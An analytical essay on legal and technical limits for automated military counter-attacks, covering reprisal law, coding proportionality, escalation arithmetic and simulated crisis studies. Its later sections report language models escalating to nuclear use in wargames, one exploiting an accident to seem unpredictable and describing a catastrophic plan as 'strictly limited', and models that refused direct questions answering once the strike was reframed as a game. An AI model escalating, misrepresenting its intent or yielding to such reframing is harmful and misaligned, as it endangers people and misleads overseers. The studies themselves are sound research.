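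A reprisal is a last resort only if the victim has first tried other ways of stopping the violations, such as protests, and the enemy has ignored a warning. The classic authority is the Naulilaa award. In October 1914, while Portugal was neutral, Portuguese soldiers in Angola killed the leader of a German party and two of its officers after a misunderstanding at the fort of Naulila. German colonial troops raided another Portuguese post later that month, and in December several hundred of them attacked Naulila itself and drove out the garrison. An arbitral tribunal ruled in 1928 that the German attacks were not lawful reprisals because Germany had no sufficient cause, had made no prior demand, and had carried out six acts of reprisal that were evidently out of proportion to the incident. The two countries were not at war, but lawyers still use the award's tests for reprisals in wartime.

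Proportion here means that a reprisal must not be excessive compared with the enemy's violation. It need not be of the same kind, and the arbitrators left open whether it had to be even approximately equal, since the German reprisals were out of all proportion anyway. This rule comes closer to the cap than any other in IHL. But it applies only to acts that would otherwise be illegal, and it limits an exception without creating a general right to hit back equally hard. A treaty that adopted a cap would also need to make clear that it creates no such right. A government might read the wording "may respond in proportion to the attack" as permission to kill forty civilians because the enemy had killed forty.

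The decision to take reprisals must come from the highest level of government. British commanders, for example, must send any request to the Ministry of Defence, and it needs Cabinet-level clearance. Reprisals must end once the enemy complies with the law.

### The bans on reprisals against civilians

States have steadily reduced the people and things that a reprisal may target. Moir's *Reappraising Reprisals against Enemy Civilians in Customary International Humanitarian Law* traces the bans from prisoners of war in 1929 to the wounded, medical staff and civilians in occupied territory in 1949, and cultural property in 1954. Additional Protocol I then added enemy civilians in general, civilian property, the natural environment and installations such as dams and nuclear power stations. Under Article 51(8), one side's violations do not release the other from its duties towards civilians. A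 state bound by the Protocol therefore cannot excuse excessive harm to the villagers in reply 3 by calling the strike a reprisal.

Such a state can direct reprisals only at military targets, which it may attack anyway. Moir explains that a reprisal can still allow it to use a lawful weapon in an otherwise unlawful way, or to use a weapon whose ban does not apply in all circumstances.

It is less certain that the ban on reprisals against civilians also binds everyone as customary law. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in two cases that it does. The first concerned Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader who ordered rocket attacks on Zagreb in May 1995 after a Croatian offensive. In a 1996 decision reviewing the charges, the judges called the ban an integral part of customary law that applies in all armed conflicts. When the tribunal convicted Martić in 2007, it also found that the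 attacks did not meet the ordinary conditions for a reprisal, because peace talks were still under way and nobody had given a formal warning.

The second case, *Kupreškić* (2000), arose after Bosnian Croat forces massacred Muslim villagers at Ahmići in Bosnia. The judges called reprisals against civilians inherently barbarous. According to *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law*, they added that even a lawful reprisal must be decided "at the highest political or military level" and not by local commanders.

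Greenwood criticised the reasoning in *Kupreškić*. Bosnia and Croatia had both joined the Protocol without reservations, so its ban applied whether or not it was custom. The villagers were also in the hands of enemy forces, and the 1949 Geneva Conventions already protected them. Britain's military manual calls the judgment unconvincing and says that most state practice contradicts it. According to the ICRC's study, it is difficult to conclude that a customary ban has formed, but equally difficult to say that a right to such reprisals survives.

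Moir thinks the ban is more likely than not customary law. Of the 94 states that voted on Article 51 in 1977, 77 supported it and only France opposed it, and 174 states have now joined the Protocol. This is good evidence of wide support, although a state can accept a treaty rule without believing it was already bound by it. Moir also concludes that the custom probably does not bind Britain or the United States, because both have consistently objected to it. The American government has argued that the ban removes a deterrent that protects civilians on all sides.

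Britain joined the Protocol in 1998 with a reservation. If an enemy makes serious and deliberate attacks on civilians, Britain claims the right to take measures that Articles 51 to 55 would otherwise forbid, including attacks on enemy civilians. The reservation allows this only to compel the enemy to stop, only after the enemy has disregarded a formal warning, and "only after a decision taken at the highest level of government". The measures must not be disproportionate to the violations or continue after they end. France, Germany, Italy and Egypt made vaguer statements. Three of these statements reserve the right to use all means that international law allows, which leaves open whether the law allows reprisals against civilians at all. The British text is the most permissive of the five, but it keeps all the conditions in Rule 145.

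### Whether a machine could make a high-level decision

A machine that chose by itself to carry out a reprisal would plainly fail the fourth condition. *Kupreškić* excludes even local commanders, and a program running on a commander's ship has no more authority to act for the government than the commander does. Greater accuracy would not change this, because the condition leaves the choice to people who answer for the state. A reprisal commits the whole state to breaking the law on purpose and may provoke the enemy to do the same. The ICRC similarly holds that, under IHL in general, people must decide whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that decision to a machine.

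A government might instead decide in advance and leave the machine to carry out the decision. In 1863, during the American Civil War, Abraham Lincoln ordered that a Confederate soldier be executed for every Union soldier killed in violation of the laws of war. The Geneva Conventions now forbid reprisals against prisoners. Lincoln, as head of government, had set both the occasion and the ratio beforehand, and a programmer could write such an order in a few lines of code. Rule 145 does not specify how long before the act leaders must decide.

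The argument's weakness is that the leaders would decide without the facts that the other conditions depend on. A missile strike on a hospital may be a deliberate crime, a guidance failure or the act of a third party. Somebody has to establish which it was, whether protests could still work, and whether the planned reprisal is excessive for that violation. Under Lincoln's order, someone would still have had to find that a killing was unlawful. If a machine settles these questions, it is making the decision, and the leaders have only authorised it to do so.

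Authorising an automated reprisal in advance is harder to dismiss when the violation is proven, the enemy has been warned and leaders have fixed the size of the response. Suppose the enemy bombs a hospital, and the cabinet establishes that the attack was deliberate and issues a public warning. It then authorises an automated system to carry out one specific reprisal against a military target if a hospital is hit again. The British reservation would still rule this out, because it requires the decision to come after the enemy has disregarded the warning. The wording in *Kupreškić* leaves a little more room. But the killings at Naulila began with a misunderstanding between people standing face to face, and an automated system could easily misjudge whether the second hit was another deliberate violation.

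There is also little reason to take that risk. A ship's gun has about a minute to stop a missile, but a reprisal is meant to change the enemy's future behavior, so a cabinet has time to meet. Once the cabinet has decided on a particular strike, an autonomous weapon could carry it out without breaching the fourth condition. Somebody would still need to be able to call the weapon back, because the enemy might agree to comply while the weapon is on its way, and the reprisal would then have to stop.

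## Turning proportionality into limits a machine can follow

The legal tests for self-defence, civilian harm and reprisals rely on words such as "necessary" and "excessive" without giving numbers. An officer can apply such words to the facts in front of her, but a program needs quantities that its sensors can measure and a rule for comparing them. Someone has to write that rule before a machine can follow a limit.

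### From detecting an attack to ending the reply

To obey a cap, a system has to recognise an attack, identify the attacker, measure the attack, predict the effects of each possible reply, compare those effects with the attack, and stop in time.

Recognising an attack is fairly easy when a missile is heading straight for a ship, because few harmless objects behave like that, but it is harder on a tense border. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a patrol system that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. It also warns that a targeting model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. According to Roscini, Lavender, an Israeli database that identifies suspected members of armed groups, seems to have produced false positives in 10% of cases during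 testing. A cap on force gives little protection against such errors. If nobody has attacked, the right amount of force is none, but the system would still calculate an allowance for the attack it had wrongly detected.

Radar alone cannot identify the attacker. An enemy could exploit this by firing from beside another country's forces, much as forged traffic can disguise the source of a cyber attack. Interception does not require knowing who attacked, since a drone about to hit the ship is dangerous whoever sent it.

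The time needed to measure the attack depends on what the system measures. The ship's computer can count four drones immediately, but the crew may need several minutes to find the wounded, and the navy may need weeks to learn what the repairs will cost. Machines can also help assess damage on land. *Monitoring War Destruction from Space* (2020) used a neural network to estimate destruction from satellite images of six Syrian cities, and its estimates rose after reported bombings. But the method needs images taken after the attack, so it would be more useful to a government that has days to decide than to a ship that must respond within seconds.

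To predict a reply's effects, the system has to estimate harm in a place the ship may not be able to see. The forecast for reply 3 would have to cover the battery's crew, the forty villagers and any ammunition that might explode near them. A purpose-based limit would also require the system to predict what the attacker will do if the ship does not reply.

The comparison is simple arithmetic when both sides are measured in the same unit, but often they are not. In those cases, someone has to decide in advance how many wounded sailors equal one destroyed radar, or tell the system to ignore one of the two.

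To stop at the cap, the system must keep a running total of what it has fired, including missiles still in flight. If three warships detect the same four drones and each applies the cap separately, they launch three full counter-attacks on the coast. The ships would have to share a single count over radio links that the enemy may be jamming. The system also has to detect when the attack is over, which is difficult because a launcher that has stopped firing may be empty or reloading.

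Small errors add up over these six steps. If each step went right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence would go right only about 74% of the time.

### Three ways to write the limit

A ratio cap limits a counter-attack in proportion to the measured attack, for example by allowing no more damage than the attack caused. It is the most literal version of Fu's proposal and also the most demanding, because the machine has to complete all six steps during the fighting.

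Before activating a system with a fixed budget, people decide which targets it may strike, in what area, for how long and how many times. The patrol ship's officer might allow three missiles in two hours, only at launchers within 30 kilometres that have fired. The machine still has to recognise a launcher, but it no longer needs to measure the attack or compare harms. Strictly speaking, such a budget is a cap only if people set it with a particular attack in mind. But they may expect the wrong attack, and three missiles may be far too many in reply to one stray drone or far too few against a fleet.

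Of the factors Roscini lists for the legal assessment of a response, the budget fixes the duration, the area, the targets and, if people choose, the weapons. It does not directly control the remaining one, the damage. For example, the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then crashes into it, cannot exceed a set time or leave set boundaries. But Enemark told a British parliamentary committee, in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, that it apparently does not call off its attack if people unexpectedly come close to the radar, and that nobody can be sure of deactivating it remotely.

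A menu lets the machine intercept but leaves every counter-strike to a person. The system may locate the launcher, aim at it and estimate the damage, but a person must order the strike. *Policy Cards* (2025) includes a similar set of machine-readable rules for a drone-planning assistant. The rules prohibit the software from using force on its own and refer every choice of target to a person. They are stricter than the menu, which would let the machine shoot down an incoming drone.

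The menu keeps the hardest judgments away from the machine but slows the response, which may matter if the launcher is about to fire again. Whoever writes the menu would also have to define interception carefully. A drone still on its launch rail is not yet incoming, and hitting it there would kill the crew, so it makes sense to treat that as a counter-strike rather than an interception.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that states must review each new weapon for legality before they use it. A fixed budget makes this review easier, because reviewers can start from the worst outcome it allows. With a ratio cap, they would have to consider every attack an enemy might make, since a larger attack permits a larger reply.

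### The ratio cap on the patrol ship

Suppose the ship's system follows a one-to-one ratio that exempts interception. The ship has a crew of ninety, and six similar batteries stand along the coast. The villagers live beside one of the batteries, and the strike would probably kill ten of them. The figures below are invented.

| Measure | The attack | Reply 2: launcher | Reply 3: battery and radar | Reply 4: all six batteries |
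|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munitions fired | 4 | 1 | 4 | 24 |
| People killed or wounded | 3 | 5 | 22 | 82 |
| Cost of the damage | $5 million | $1 million | $40 million | $240 million |

If the cap is on munitions, the ship may destroy either the launcher or the whole battery. If the cap is on the cost of the damage, it may destroy only the launcher. If the cap is on casualties, it is not allowed to strike back. The choice of measure therefore determines whether the ship may kill or wound twenty-two people.

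Each measure can also change its answer depending on how one defines it:

- Munitions differ in power. If each drone carries 40 kilograms of explosive and each of the ship's missiles carries 200, a cap based on explosive weight would forbid even the launcher strike, although the ship would fire only one missile against four drones.
- Casualties can include the people whom the attack endangered. The drones put all ninety sailors at risk, and a limit of ninety would permit even reply 4.
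- Cost can mean what each side spent. If a drone costs $50,000 and a missile $1 million, one missile costs five times as much as the entire attack. Without the exemption for interception, such a cap might stop the ship from defending itself.

A designer could require the reply to satisfy all three measures in the table. Here that would allow only interception, as the menu does. Unlike the menu, though, it would not let a person authorise more when the situation calls for it.

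None of the measures takes into account whether the launcher can fire again, which determines whether reply 2 counts as self-defence. Counting munitions would permit forty missiles in reply to forty cheap drones that all miss, but only one in reply to a missile that sinks the ship. The casualty measure adds villagers and soldiers together, so the system would need a separate limit on civilian harm. If both sides used such systems, each reply could count as a new attack and permit another reply.

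### Whether "reasonable" and "excessive" can be coded

Roscini says translating legal concepts into code is perhaps the main challenge for AI in self-defence. He quotes Ashley Deeks, Noam Lubell and Daragh Murray on the difficulty of turning "contested and malleable concepts" into "discrete, binary decision trees". A speed limit is easy to encode because a car is either above it or not, but whether a state had a reasonable alternative to force depends partly on how the attacker would react to a demand to stop, which no sensor can measure.

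He also cites Taylor Woodcock, who considers algorithms that try to reproduce the weighing required by the civilian-harm rule "not fit for purpose". In her view, they miss the context and value judgments involved. Enemark similarly argues that the values being weighed have no common unit, and asks how anyone could measure the worth of a human life against that of a military objective.

Part of this argument is out of date. Roscini relies on a 2019 ICRC report for the claim that AI systems cannot understand concepts or reason abstractly, but language models have since become much better at applying legal concepts to written facts. The problem of comparing values remains, though human commanders have no common unit for comparing them either. Enemark sees a difference between the two because a person exercises moral judgment while a machine only computes. If he is right, a machine that reached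 the same answers as good commanders would still not be an acceptable substitute for them, however well it performed in tests.

The quantitative reading would ease the problem, as Roscini accepts, because a machine can compare two amounts of damage more easily than it can weigh damage against the need to repel an attack. But the patrol ship example shows that someone still has to choose the measure, and that choice is a value judgment. Most scholars also reject this reading of the law.

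Another answer is for people to set a threshold well below the point where reasonable commanders would start to disagree about what is "excessive", and have the system refer anything above it to a person. The system then does not have to make that judgment itself. Some armed forces already use such a threshold, called a non-combatant casualty cut-off value. If planners expect a strike to kill more civilians than that, a more senior commander has to approve it. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) similarly predicts that weighing a threat against the risks of a countermeasure will usually involve some human control.

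A strike below the threshold can still be unlawful, because even one civilian death can be excessive if the target has little military value. The safest threshold for a machine acting alone is therefore zero expected civilian harm, because the machine then has no harm to weigh against military value. It could still destroy an isolated launcher but would have to refer reply 3 to the officer. This threshold works only if the estimate of harm is reliable.

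### AI estimates of damage

AI may be more useful for producing that estimate than for deciding what to do with it. Roscini lists models that simulate the blast and likely casualties from different weapons, maps that predict where civilians will gather, and tools that assess damage from images after a strike. These could help a person choosing from the menu as much as they could help a machine applying a ratio.

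*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) reports a Center for Naval Analyses study of more than 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. The study sorted the causes into misidentification and collateral damage, and proposed that AI could warn of civilians passing through an area or detect changes in the scene since the damage estimate. For reply 3, AI might warn the officer that a group of villagers has just walked up to the battery. She could then hold fire, so the warning would be a clear benefit even if nobody ever encodes proportionality.

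The estimates can be wrong, and Enemark argues that people need enough time to check them. A simulation in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) illustrates the danger of relying on a single score. It weighed military advantage against the risk of collateral damage, and the balance was acceptable at first. But when uncertainty about the surroundings was high, the advantage turned negative while the risk to civilians stayed elevated, even though the model limited the machine's autonomy.

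Better tools may also raise the legal standard. A state must judge necessity and proportionality on the information reasonably available to it, and Roscini suggests that AI will make more information available. A navy that has a good casualty model and fires without using it might then find its decision harder to defend.

### Tests of coded rules

Tests from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how well machines follow such rules, but none involved a cap tied to an enemy's attack.

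The most direct evidence on encoding proportionality comes from *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Three experts in military law turned the principles of IHL into checklists. The proportionality checklist compares the expected military advantage with the anticipated civilian harm, using earlier cases as a guide. Five language models judged whether a plan was lawful in each of 27 scenarios. On average, they agreed with human experts 88.9% of the time when they used the checklists and 71.1% when they relied on their own judgment. The checklists also reduced the share of lawful decisions wrongly marked as violations from 20.0% to 6.2%. This suggests that experts can turn at least part of the weighing into rules a machine can apply. But the models judged written plans, and a weapon would also have to establish the facts.

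Li and colleagues also asked nine models to plan operations themselves, in 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, complied with the law in 92.0% of the decisions that tested it, and the worst, the small Llama-3.2-3B, in 31.0%. Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of all violations. Some of the large models' scores may be too high, because three of the nine models also served as judges.

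The poor results of the small models matter because a weapon may have to rely on its own onboard computer when the enemy jams its communications. On a laptop, the three small models took about 27 to 31 seconds per decision. Compressing them made them faster, but they still met a five-second limit in fewer than 15% of scenarios, and Llama's compliance fell to 7.5%.

When the researchers replaced 40% of the tactical details with conflicting reports, the decision-quality score of even the strongest model, Claude, fell from 0.84 to 0.48. When they removed information instead, models often compared only troop numbers. A ratio cap would require a similarly crude comparison.

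A limit also has to hold throughout a crisis. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with three older models, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, and scored the strikes they chose by a simulated civilian-casualty value. The average rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. The study measured the models' tendencies, not their compliance with a limit, but the rise is a good reason to set a limit on total civilian casualties in advance instead of letting a model judge each strike separately.

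*A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) tested written rules of engagement at a simulated checkpoint. One rule required at least one unit at every gate, and one order would have broken it by sending everything to the east gate. For each order, the software retrieved the three rules most similar to it in wording. A language model then drafted a plan, and the same model checked it under different instructions. Gemma-2B succeeded in all ten missions and took 4.17 seconds on average. Qwen-2.5-7B averaged 6.79 seconds and failed completely in the category that tested compliance with the rules.

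Ten missions are too few to show that any model is reliable, and the main success score came from the model's own checks. The retrieval method would also be risky for a cap. If an order to "silence the coast" does not resemble the cap's wording, the system might never retrieve the cap for the model.

Software can enforce simple limits without using a language model. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes a separate checker that examines each action a model proposes and blocks those that break a precise rule. Such a checker could enforce a fixed budget by counting missiles, reading a clock and comparing coordinates. It could enforce the menu by blocking any counter-strike that a person has not authorised. To enforce a ratio cap, it would depend on the estimates of harm that the system supplied.

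According to the same paper, when compliance depends on the model, developers can guarantee it only with a stated probability. That is weak assurance for a weapon that fires often, since a system that obeys its limit in 99% of engagements would have about a 63% chance of breaking it at least once in a hundred, if the errors are independent. A checker avoids this problem for rules about number, time and place, but it cannot tell whether the system has identified the target correctly. If the system mistakes a fishing boat for a launcher, the checker will let it fire as long as the boat is inside the permitted area and the system has not used all the missiles it is allowed.

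## Whether a cap would slow escalation or weaken deterrence

Machines can follow some limits on counter-attacks, but a government would still want to know whether a cap would make the country safer. Supporters expect a cap to slow escalation, in which each side answers the other with more force until a small incident becomes a war. Opponents fear it would weaken deterrence, because an enemy who expects a small reply has less reason to hold back. A cap could easily slow escalation and weaken deterrence at the same time.

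### Why fast replies might get out of hand

The first argument for a cap is that two opposing automatic counter-strike systems could exchange many strikes before either government learned that the first had landed. Writers on military AI call this a "flash war", after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, partly because trading programs were reacting to one another. The term appears in *Algorithmic Stability*, a report on crisis games held in early 2023 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank unrelated to Tsinghua's CISS.

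The next premise is that machines make mistakes and the other side may take a mistake for an attack. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an anti-radar missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Britain was an ally, so nobody fired back. A rival with an automatic counter-strike system might have fired back before anyone could explain the mistake.

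The argument also assumes that counter-attacks tend to be larger than the attacks that provoke them. If all this is true, an accident could grow into a serious battle within minutes, and a cap would keep the damage small until people took over. It would not give them more time to intervene, because the machines could keep firing just as fast.

A compulsory pause would give people more time to intervene. A pause helped in the 2010 flash crash, when the Chicago exchange halted trading in a key futures contract for five seconds and prices began to recover soon afterwards. The exchange could impose that halt because it had authority over everyone who traded there. Hostile states have no common authority, so each would have to build the limit into its own weapons.

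### The arithmetic of repeated replies

Suppose each side returns k times the force it thinks it received, and overestimates that force by a fraction e. The first reply is then k(1 + e) times the first blow. The other side responds by the same rule, so the nth reply is (k(1 + e))^n times the first blow.

If both sides overestimate by a fifth (e = 0.2), ten replies give these results, as multiples of the first blow:

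| Ratio k | Size of the tenth reply | Total force, including the first blow |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 357 | 802 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 32 |
| 0.83 | 1 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.006 | 2.5 |

If each side tries to match what it thinks it received, each reply is 1.2 times the last, and an attack with four drones leads to a tenth reply equal to about 25 drones. To keep the exchange level, each side must return only about 0.83 (1/1.2) of what it perceives. The exchange then continues indefinitely with the same amount of force. It dies out only at a lower ratio, which also limits the total force used. At k = 0.5, that total stays below 2.5 times the first attack, however many replies follow.

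A one-to-one cap is too high to prevent escalation if both sides overestimate the attacks they receive. Capping only one side may also not be enough. If the enemy returns twice what it perceives, the capped side must limit its response to about 0.35 times what it perceives to keep the exchange from growing.

The formula does not include the speed of replies. Ten replies take ten days at one a day, which gives diplomats time to talk, but only five minutes at thirty seconds each.

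The growth depends on both sides erring in the same direction. If each is as likely to see 20% too little as 20% too much, the tenth reply under one-to-one matching is on average the same size as the first blow, though there is still about a 5% chance that it is more than 2.7 times as large. There is no obvious reason why a radar would consistently count too many incoming drones. A persistent bias is more likely when a system has to estimate damage or danger, because designers who are afraid of missing an attack may set it to assume the worst.

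### What happens when people try to match a force

People do overestimate in at least one setting. In *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003), Shergill, Bays and colleagues asked six pairs of volunteers to take turns pressing on each other's index finger. A motor started each trial by pressing on one person's finger with a force of 0.25 newtons, about the weight of 25 grams. The volunteers then had to press with the same force they had just felt, and neither knew the other's instructions. The force rose in every pair, by an average of 38% per turn. At that rate it grows about thirteenfold in eight turns, and each person would have to aim for about 72% of what they felt to keep the force constant.

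The researchers then tested twelve other people individually. A motor pressed on a finger of the left hand, and the volunteer had to reproduce the force. Volunteers consistently used too much force when they pressed on the finger directly with the other hand, but came much closer when they moved a joystick that controlled the motor. According to the researchers, the brain predicts the sensations caused by a person's own movements and partly cancels them, so a force we produce ourselves feels about half as strong.

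This is good evidence that two sides can escalate while both sincerely try to be fair. It applies only weakly to weapons, because the bias came from the sense of touch and shrank when people used a joystick-controlled machine instead of pressing on the finger directly. Ordering a missile strike is more like using the joystick. Armed forces may still have a similar problem for a different reason, since they see their own wounded at once but may know the enemy's losses only from satellite images.

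### Tit-for-tat when players make mistakes

An accidental exchange can also continue without any bias. Game theorists study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player scores higher in any single round by defecting, but both do better over time if both cooperate. A player using the tit-for-tat strategy cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. This strategy won computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980.

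Tit-for-tat copes badly with accidents. If one player defects by mistake, the other defects in the next round, and they keep taking turns to punish each other until another mistake breaks the pattern. *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma* (Grim, 1996) recounts that Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund showed in 1992 that, when moves can go wrong, tit-for-tat eventually loses to a more generous version that forgives about one defection in three. If both players use that version, a mistake leads to two retaliations on average. In Grim's own model, even more generous strategies did better.

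In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared three ways of dealing with such errors. Generosity worked well against players who had not adapted to mistakes. Contrition, in which a player who has defected by accident accepts the punishment without retaliating, did better against players who had adapted. A third strategy, which switches its choice whenever the last round went badly, was not robust.

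A one-to-one cap permits the same response as tit-for-tat, so two machines that always use their full allowance could keep exchanging fire indefinitely after an accident. Generosity corresponds roughly to a ratio below one. A cap has no equivalent of contrition, which may be the more useful rule. Under that rule, if the patrol ship's system fired at the coast by mistake, the ship would have to accept the reply without firing back. Its crew or software would need to notice the mistake before the reply arrived, and few commanders would find it easy to do nothing while under fire.

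The theory is a limited guide to war. Its players can only cooperate or defect, so it can show retaliation continuing but not escalating. It also assumes that both sides can play the next round, but a real attack may leave one side unable to respond.

### Wargames with human players

Evidence about machines in a crisis comes mostly from games. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the American research organisation RAND, describes a wargame about states that use AI and autonomous systems, in which the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. The report also predicts that machines will be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

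If that prediction is right, it weakens the case for relying on a cap alone. Suppose the coastal state aims its next shot into the sea to show that it wants to stop. A human officer might understand the gesture, but a system that measures munitions would record another attack and fire back as much as the cap allowed.

RAND called its report exploratory. A wargame can show how escalation might happen but gives little evidence of how often it would. The players also had little reliable information about how AI-enabled weapons behave in combat against each other, because states have hardly any experience of such combat.

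People are prone to escalation too. CSIS's *The Coming Storm*, a study of crisis games about the war in Ukraine, found that most participants felt drawn to escalate in every scenario, although they expected little competitive advantage from it. A cap on machines might therefore give people control in time, but they might then escalate the crisis themselves.

### Language models in simulated crises

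Since 2024, researchers have also had language models play the leaders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how 107 national security experts and players simulated by language models responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to a later summary by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed. The models in both studies are now very old.

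In the most detailed recent study, *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action could differ from the announced intention, and the 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

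At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. When models backed down, they only reduced the violence. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the enemy, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender.

Payne also built accidents into the games. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15% chance of becoming a more extreme one, and only the side responsible knew that this was unintended. Accidents happened in 86% of the games, and some models tried to exploit them. In one game, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its accident might lead the opponent to believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice. In one of these cases, it had described its plan as "controlled" and "strictly limited".

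A cap on the counter-attack a system chooses does not necessarily limit the damage it causes. If a missile aimed at a launcher hits a fuel depot instead, the reply may exceed the cap even though the system calculated it correctly.

Results from a scenario about protecting an alliance suggest that restraint works when both sides practise it. When GPT-5.2 played against itself, the game ran for all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. GPT-5.2 and Claude escalated much further when they played each other, and Claude and Gemini further still. Nobody had imposed a limit on GPT-5.2, though, and Payne suspects that its restraint came from training on human ratings, which may reward harmless-sounding answers. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in open-ended games but used them in every game with a deadline. If a developer relied on a model's tendency towards restraint instead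 of a fixed limit, a change of circumstances could remove the protection without warning.

### What the simulations can show about weapons

The patrol ship's defensive system tracks objects and calculates where to fire, usually with fixed rules or small, specialised neural networks. Unlike a language model playing a president, it does not factor in its country's reputation. The simulations are therefore weak evidence of how such a system would behave against another one. They are more relevant to software that advises commanders, which may well use language models and could recommend a larger response than the situation calls for.

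The results also depend on details that should not matter. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers changed models' decisions by rewording a crisis prompt or running it again. It also notes that models' advice on foreign policy varies with which state is acting. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? Try Asking It in Japanese* (2026) gave nine models the same history of a conflict between two imaginary countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons, and asked for a single decision in the tenth round, varying only the language of the prompt. The title suggests that the language affected the models' recommendations. Several models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the strike was presented as a move in an academic game.

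Payne's scoring also encouraged escalation. The side that chose the more escalatory action in a turn generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A player who held back automatically lost territory, whereas a real state that holds back may gain allies or avoid a war it would have lost. Payne warns that 21 games are too few to support firm statistical conclusions, and that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the rest of the scenarios they were part of.

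None of these studies compared players with a cap to players without one, so they cannot show whether a cap tied to the enemy's attack would work better than a fixed budget or a compulsory pause. Payne's code is public, so researchers could test a cap by barring one or both sides from escalating beyond the opponent's previous move.

### The objection from deterrence

Deterrence depends on what an enemy expects. A government considering an attack compares what it might gain with what it might lose, and a published cap lets it calculate the most it can lose. Suppose a state wants to destroy a rival's $40 million radar because the radar guards a strait the attacker hopes to control. Under a one-to-one cap on damage, the attacker knows before it fires that the reply will do no more than $40 million in damage. If the strait is worth more than that, the attacker still comes out ahead, and a rich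 state could repeat the attack many times.

An attacker expects to lose even less if the victim may never find out who attacked. If a state expects its rival to identify it only half the time, and the reply equals the attack, its expected loss is half the damage it does. To offset this, the reply would have to be at least twice as large as the attack, assuming the attacker values the damage as highly as the victim does. Economists make the same argument about fines, which have to be larger if the police rarely catch anyone. But once both sides were firing openly and overestimating each other's attacks by a fifth, a ratio of two would make each reply 2.4 times as large as the one before. Keeping the exchange level would require a ratio of about 0.83. A ratio high enough to deter the first attack may therefore make an accidental exchange much worse.

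If the cap is based only on actual damage, an attacker loses little more than its munitions when an attack fails. The force on the coast could launch four drones at the ship every night until one got through.

Uncertainty also deters. The American economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a threat can be effective even if the side making it would rather not carry it out, because a crisis may escalate beyond anyone's control. Supporters of a cap want to reduce that danger, but doing so would also reduce the fear of it, which may be the only thing holding some attackers back.

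Some governments openly threaten to reply with more force than they receive. In the 1950s the United States threatened to answer conventional attacks with nuclear weapons. In 2008 Gadi Eisenkot, who then headed Israel's northern command, said that Israel would use disproportionate force against villages from which its enemies fired. Israel's border with Lebanon was mostly quiet between the 2006 war and October 2023, which supporters of this approach can cite in its favor. No one can know how much the threat contributed to that quiet, since both sides also had other reasons to avoid a war.

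Payne's games offer some support for the objection. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other two models, despite having the larger nuclear arsenal. Its opponents rated it highly for doing what it said, but because its words and actions were mostly restrained, they learned that they could safely escalate against it. In its eight games with deadlines, it was far more aggressive and won six.

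But GPT-5.2 often replied with less than it received, whereas a state under a one-to-one cap could match every attack. Payne's scoring also penalized any player who stayed at a lower level of escalation than its opponent. These games are therefore clearer evidence of the danger of replying too weakly than of the danger of a cap at parity.

In the same games, large threats usually failed to make the opponent back down. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and only 18% of the time once a player had used tactical weapons. The threats that worked came from players who had already shown that they would carry them out. Gemini, which deliberately built a reputation for unpredictability, won four of its twelve games against the other models, the fewest of the three.

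### Capping only the automatic part

The most promising reply to the objection is to cap only what machines may do by themselves. The patrol ship's system might be allowed to shoot down the drones and destroy the launcher, but a person would have to order any larger strike. The ship's government could still lawfully decide the next morning to destroy the whole battery. An attacker would then know how much damage to expect in the first few minutes, but not how much might follow.

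This removes most of the objection, because punishment rarely has to be fast. It also keeps the main benefit of a cap. If both sides limited their automatic replies to half the force they perceived, and their machines overestimated that force by a fifth, the machines could together use no more than 2.5 times the force of the first attack before people took over.

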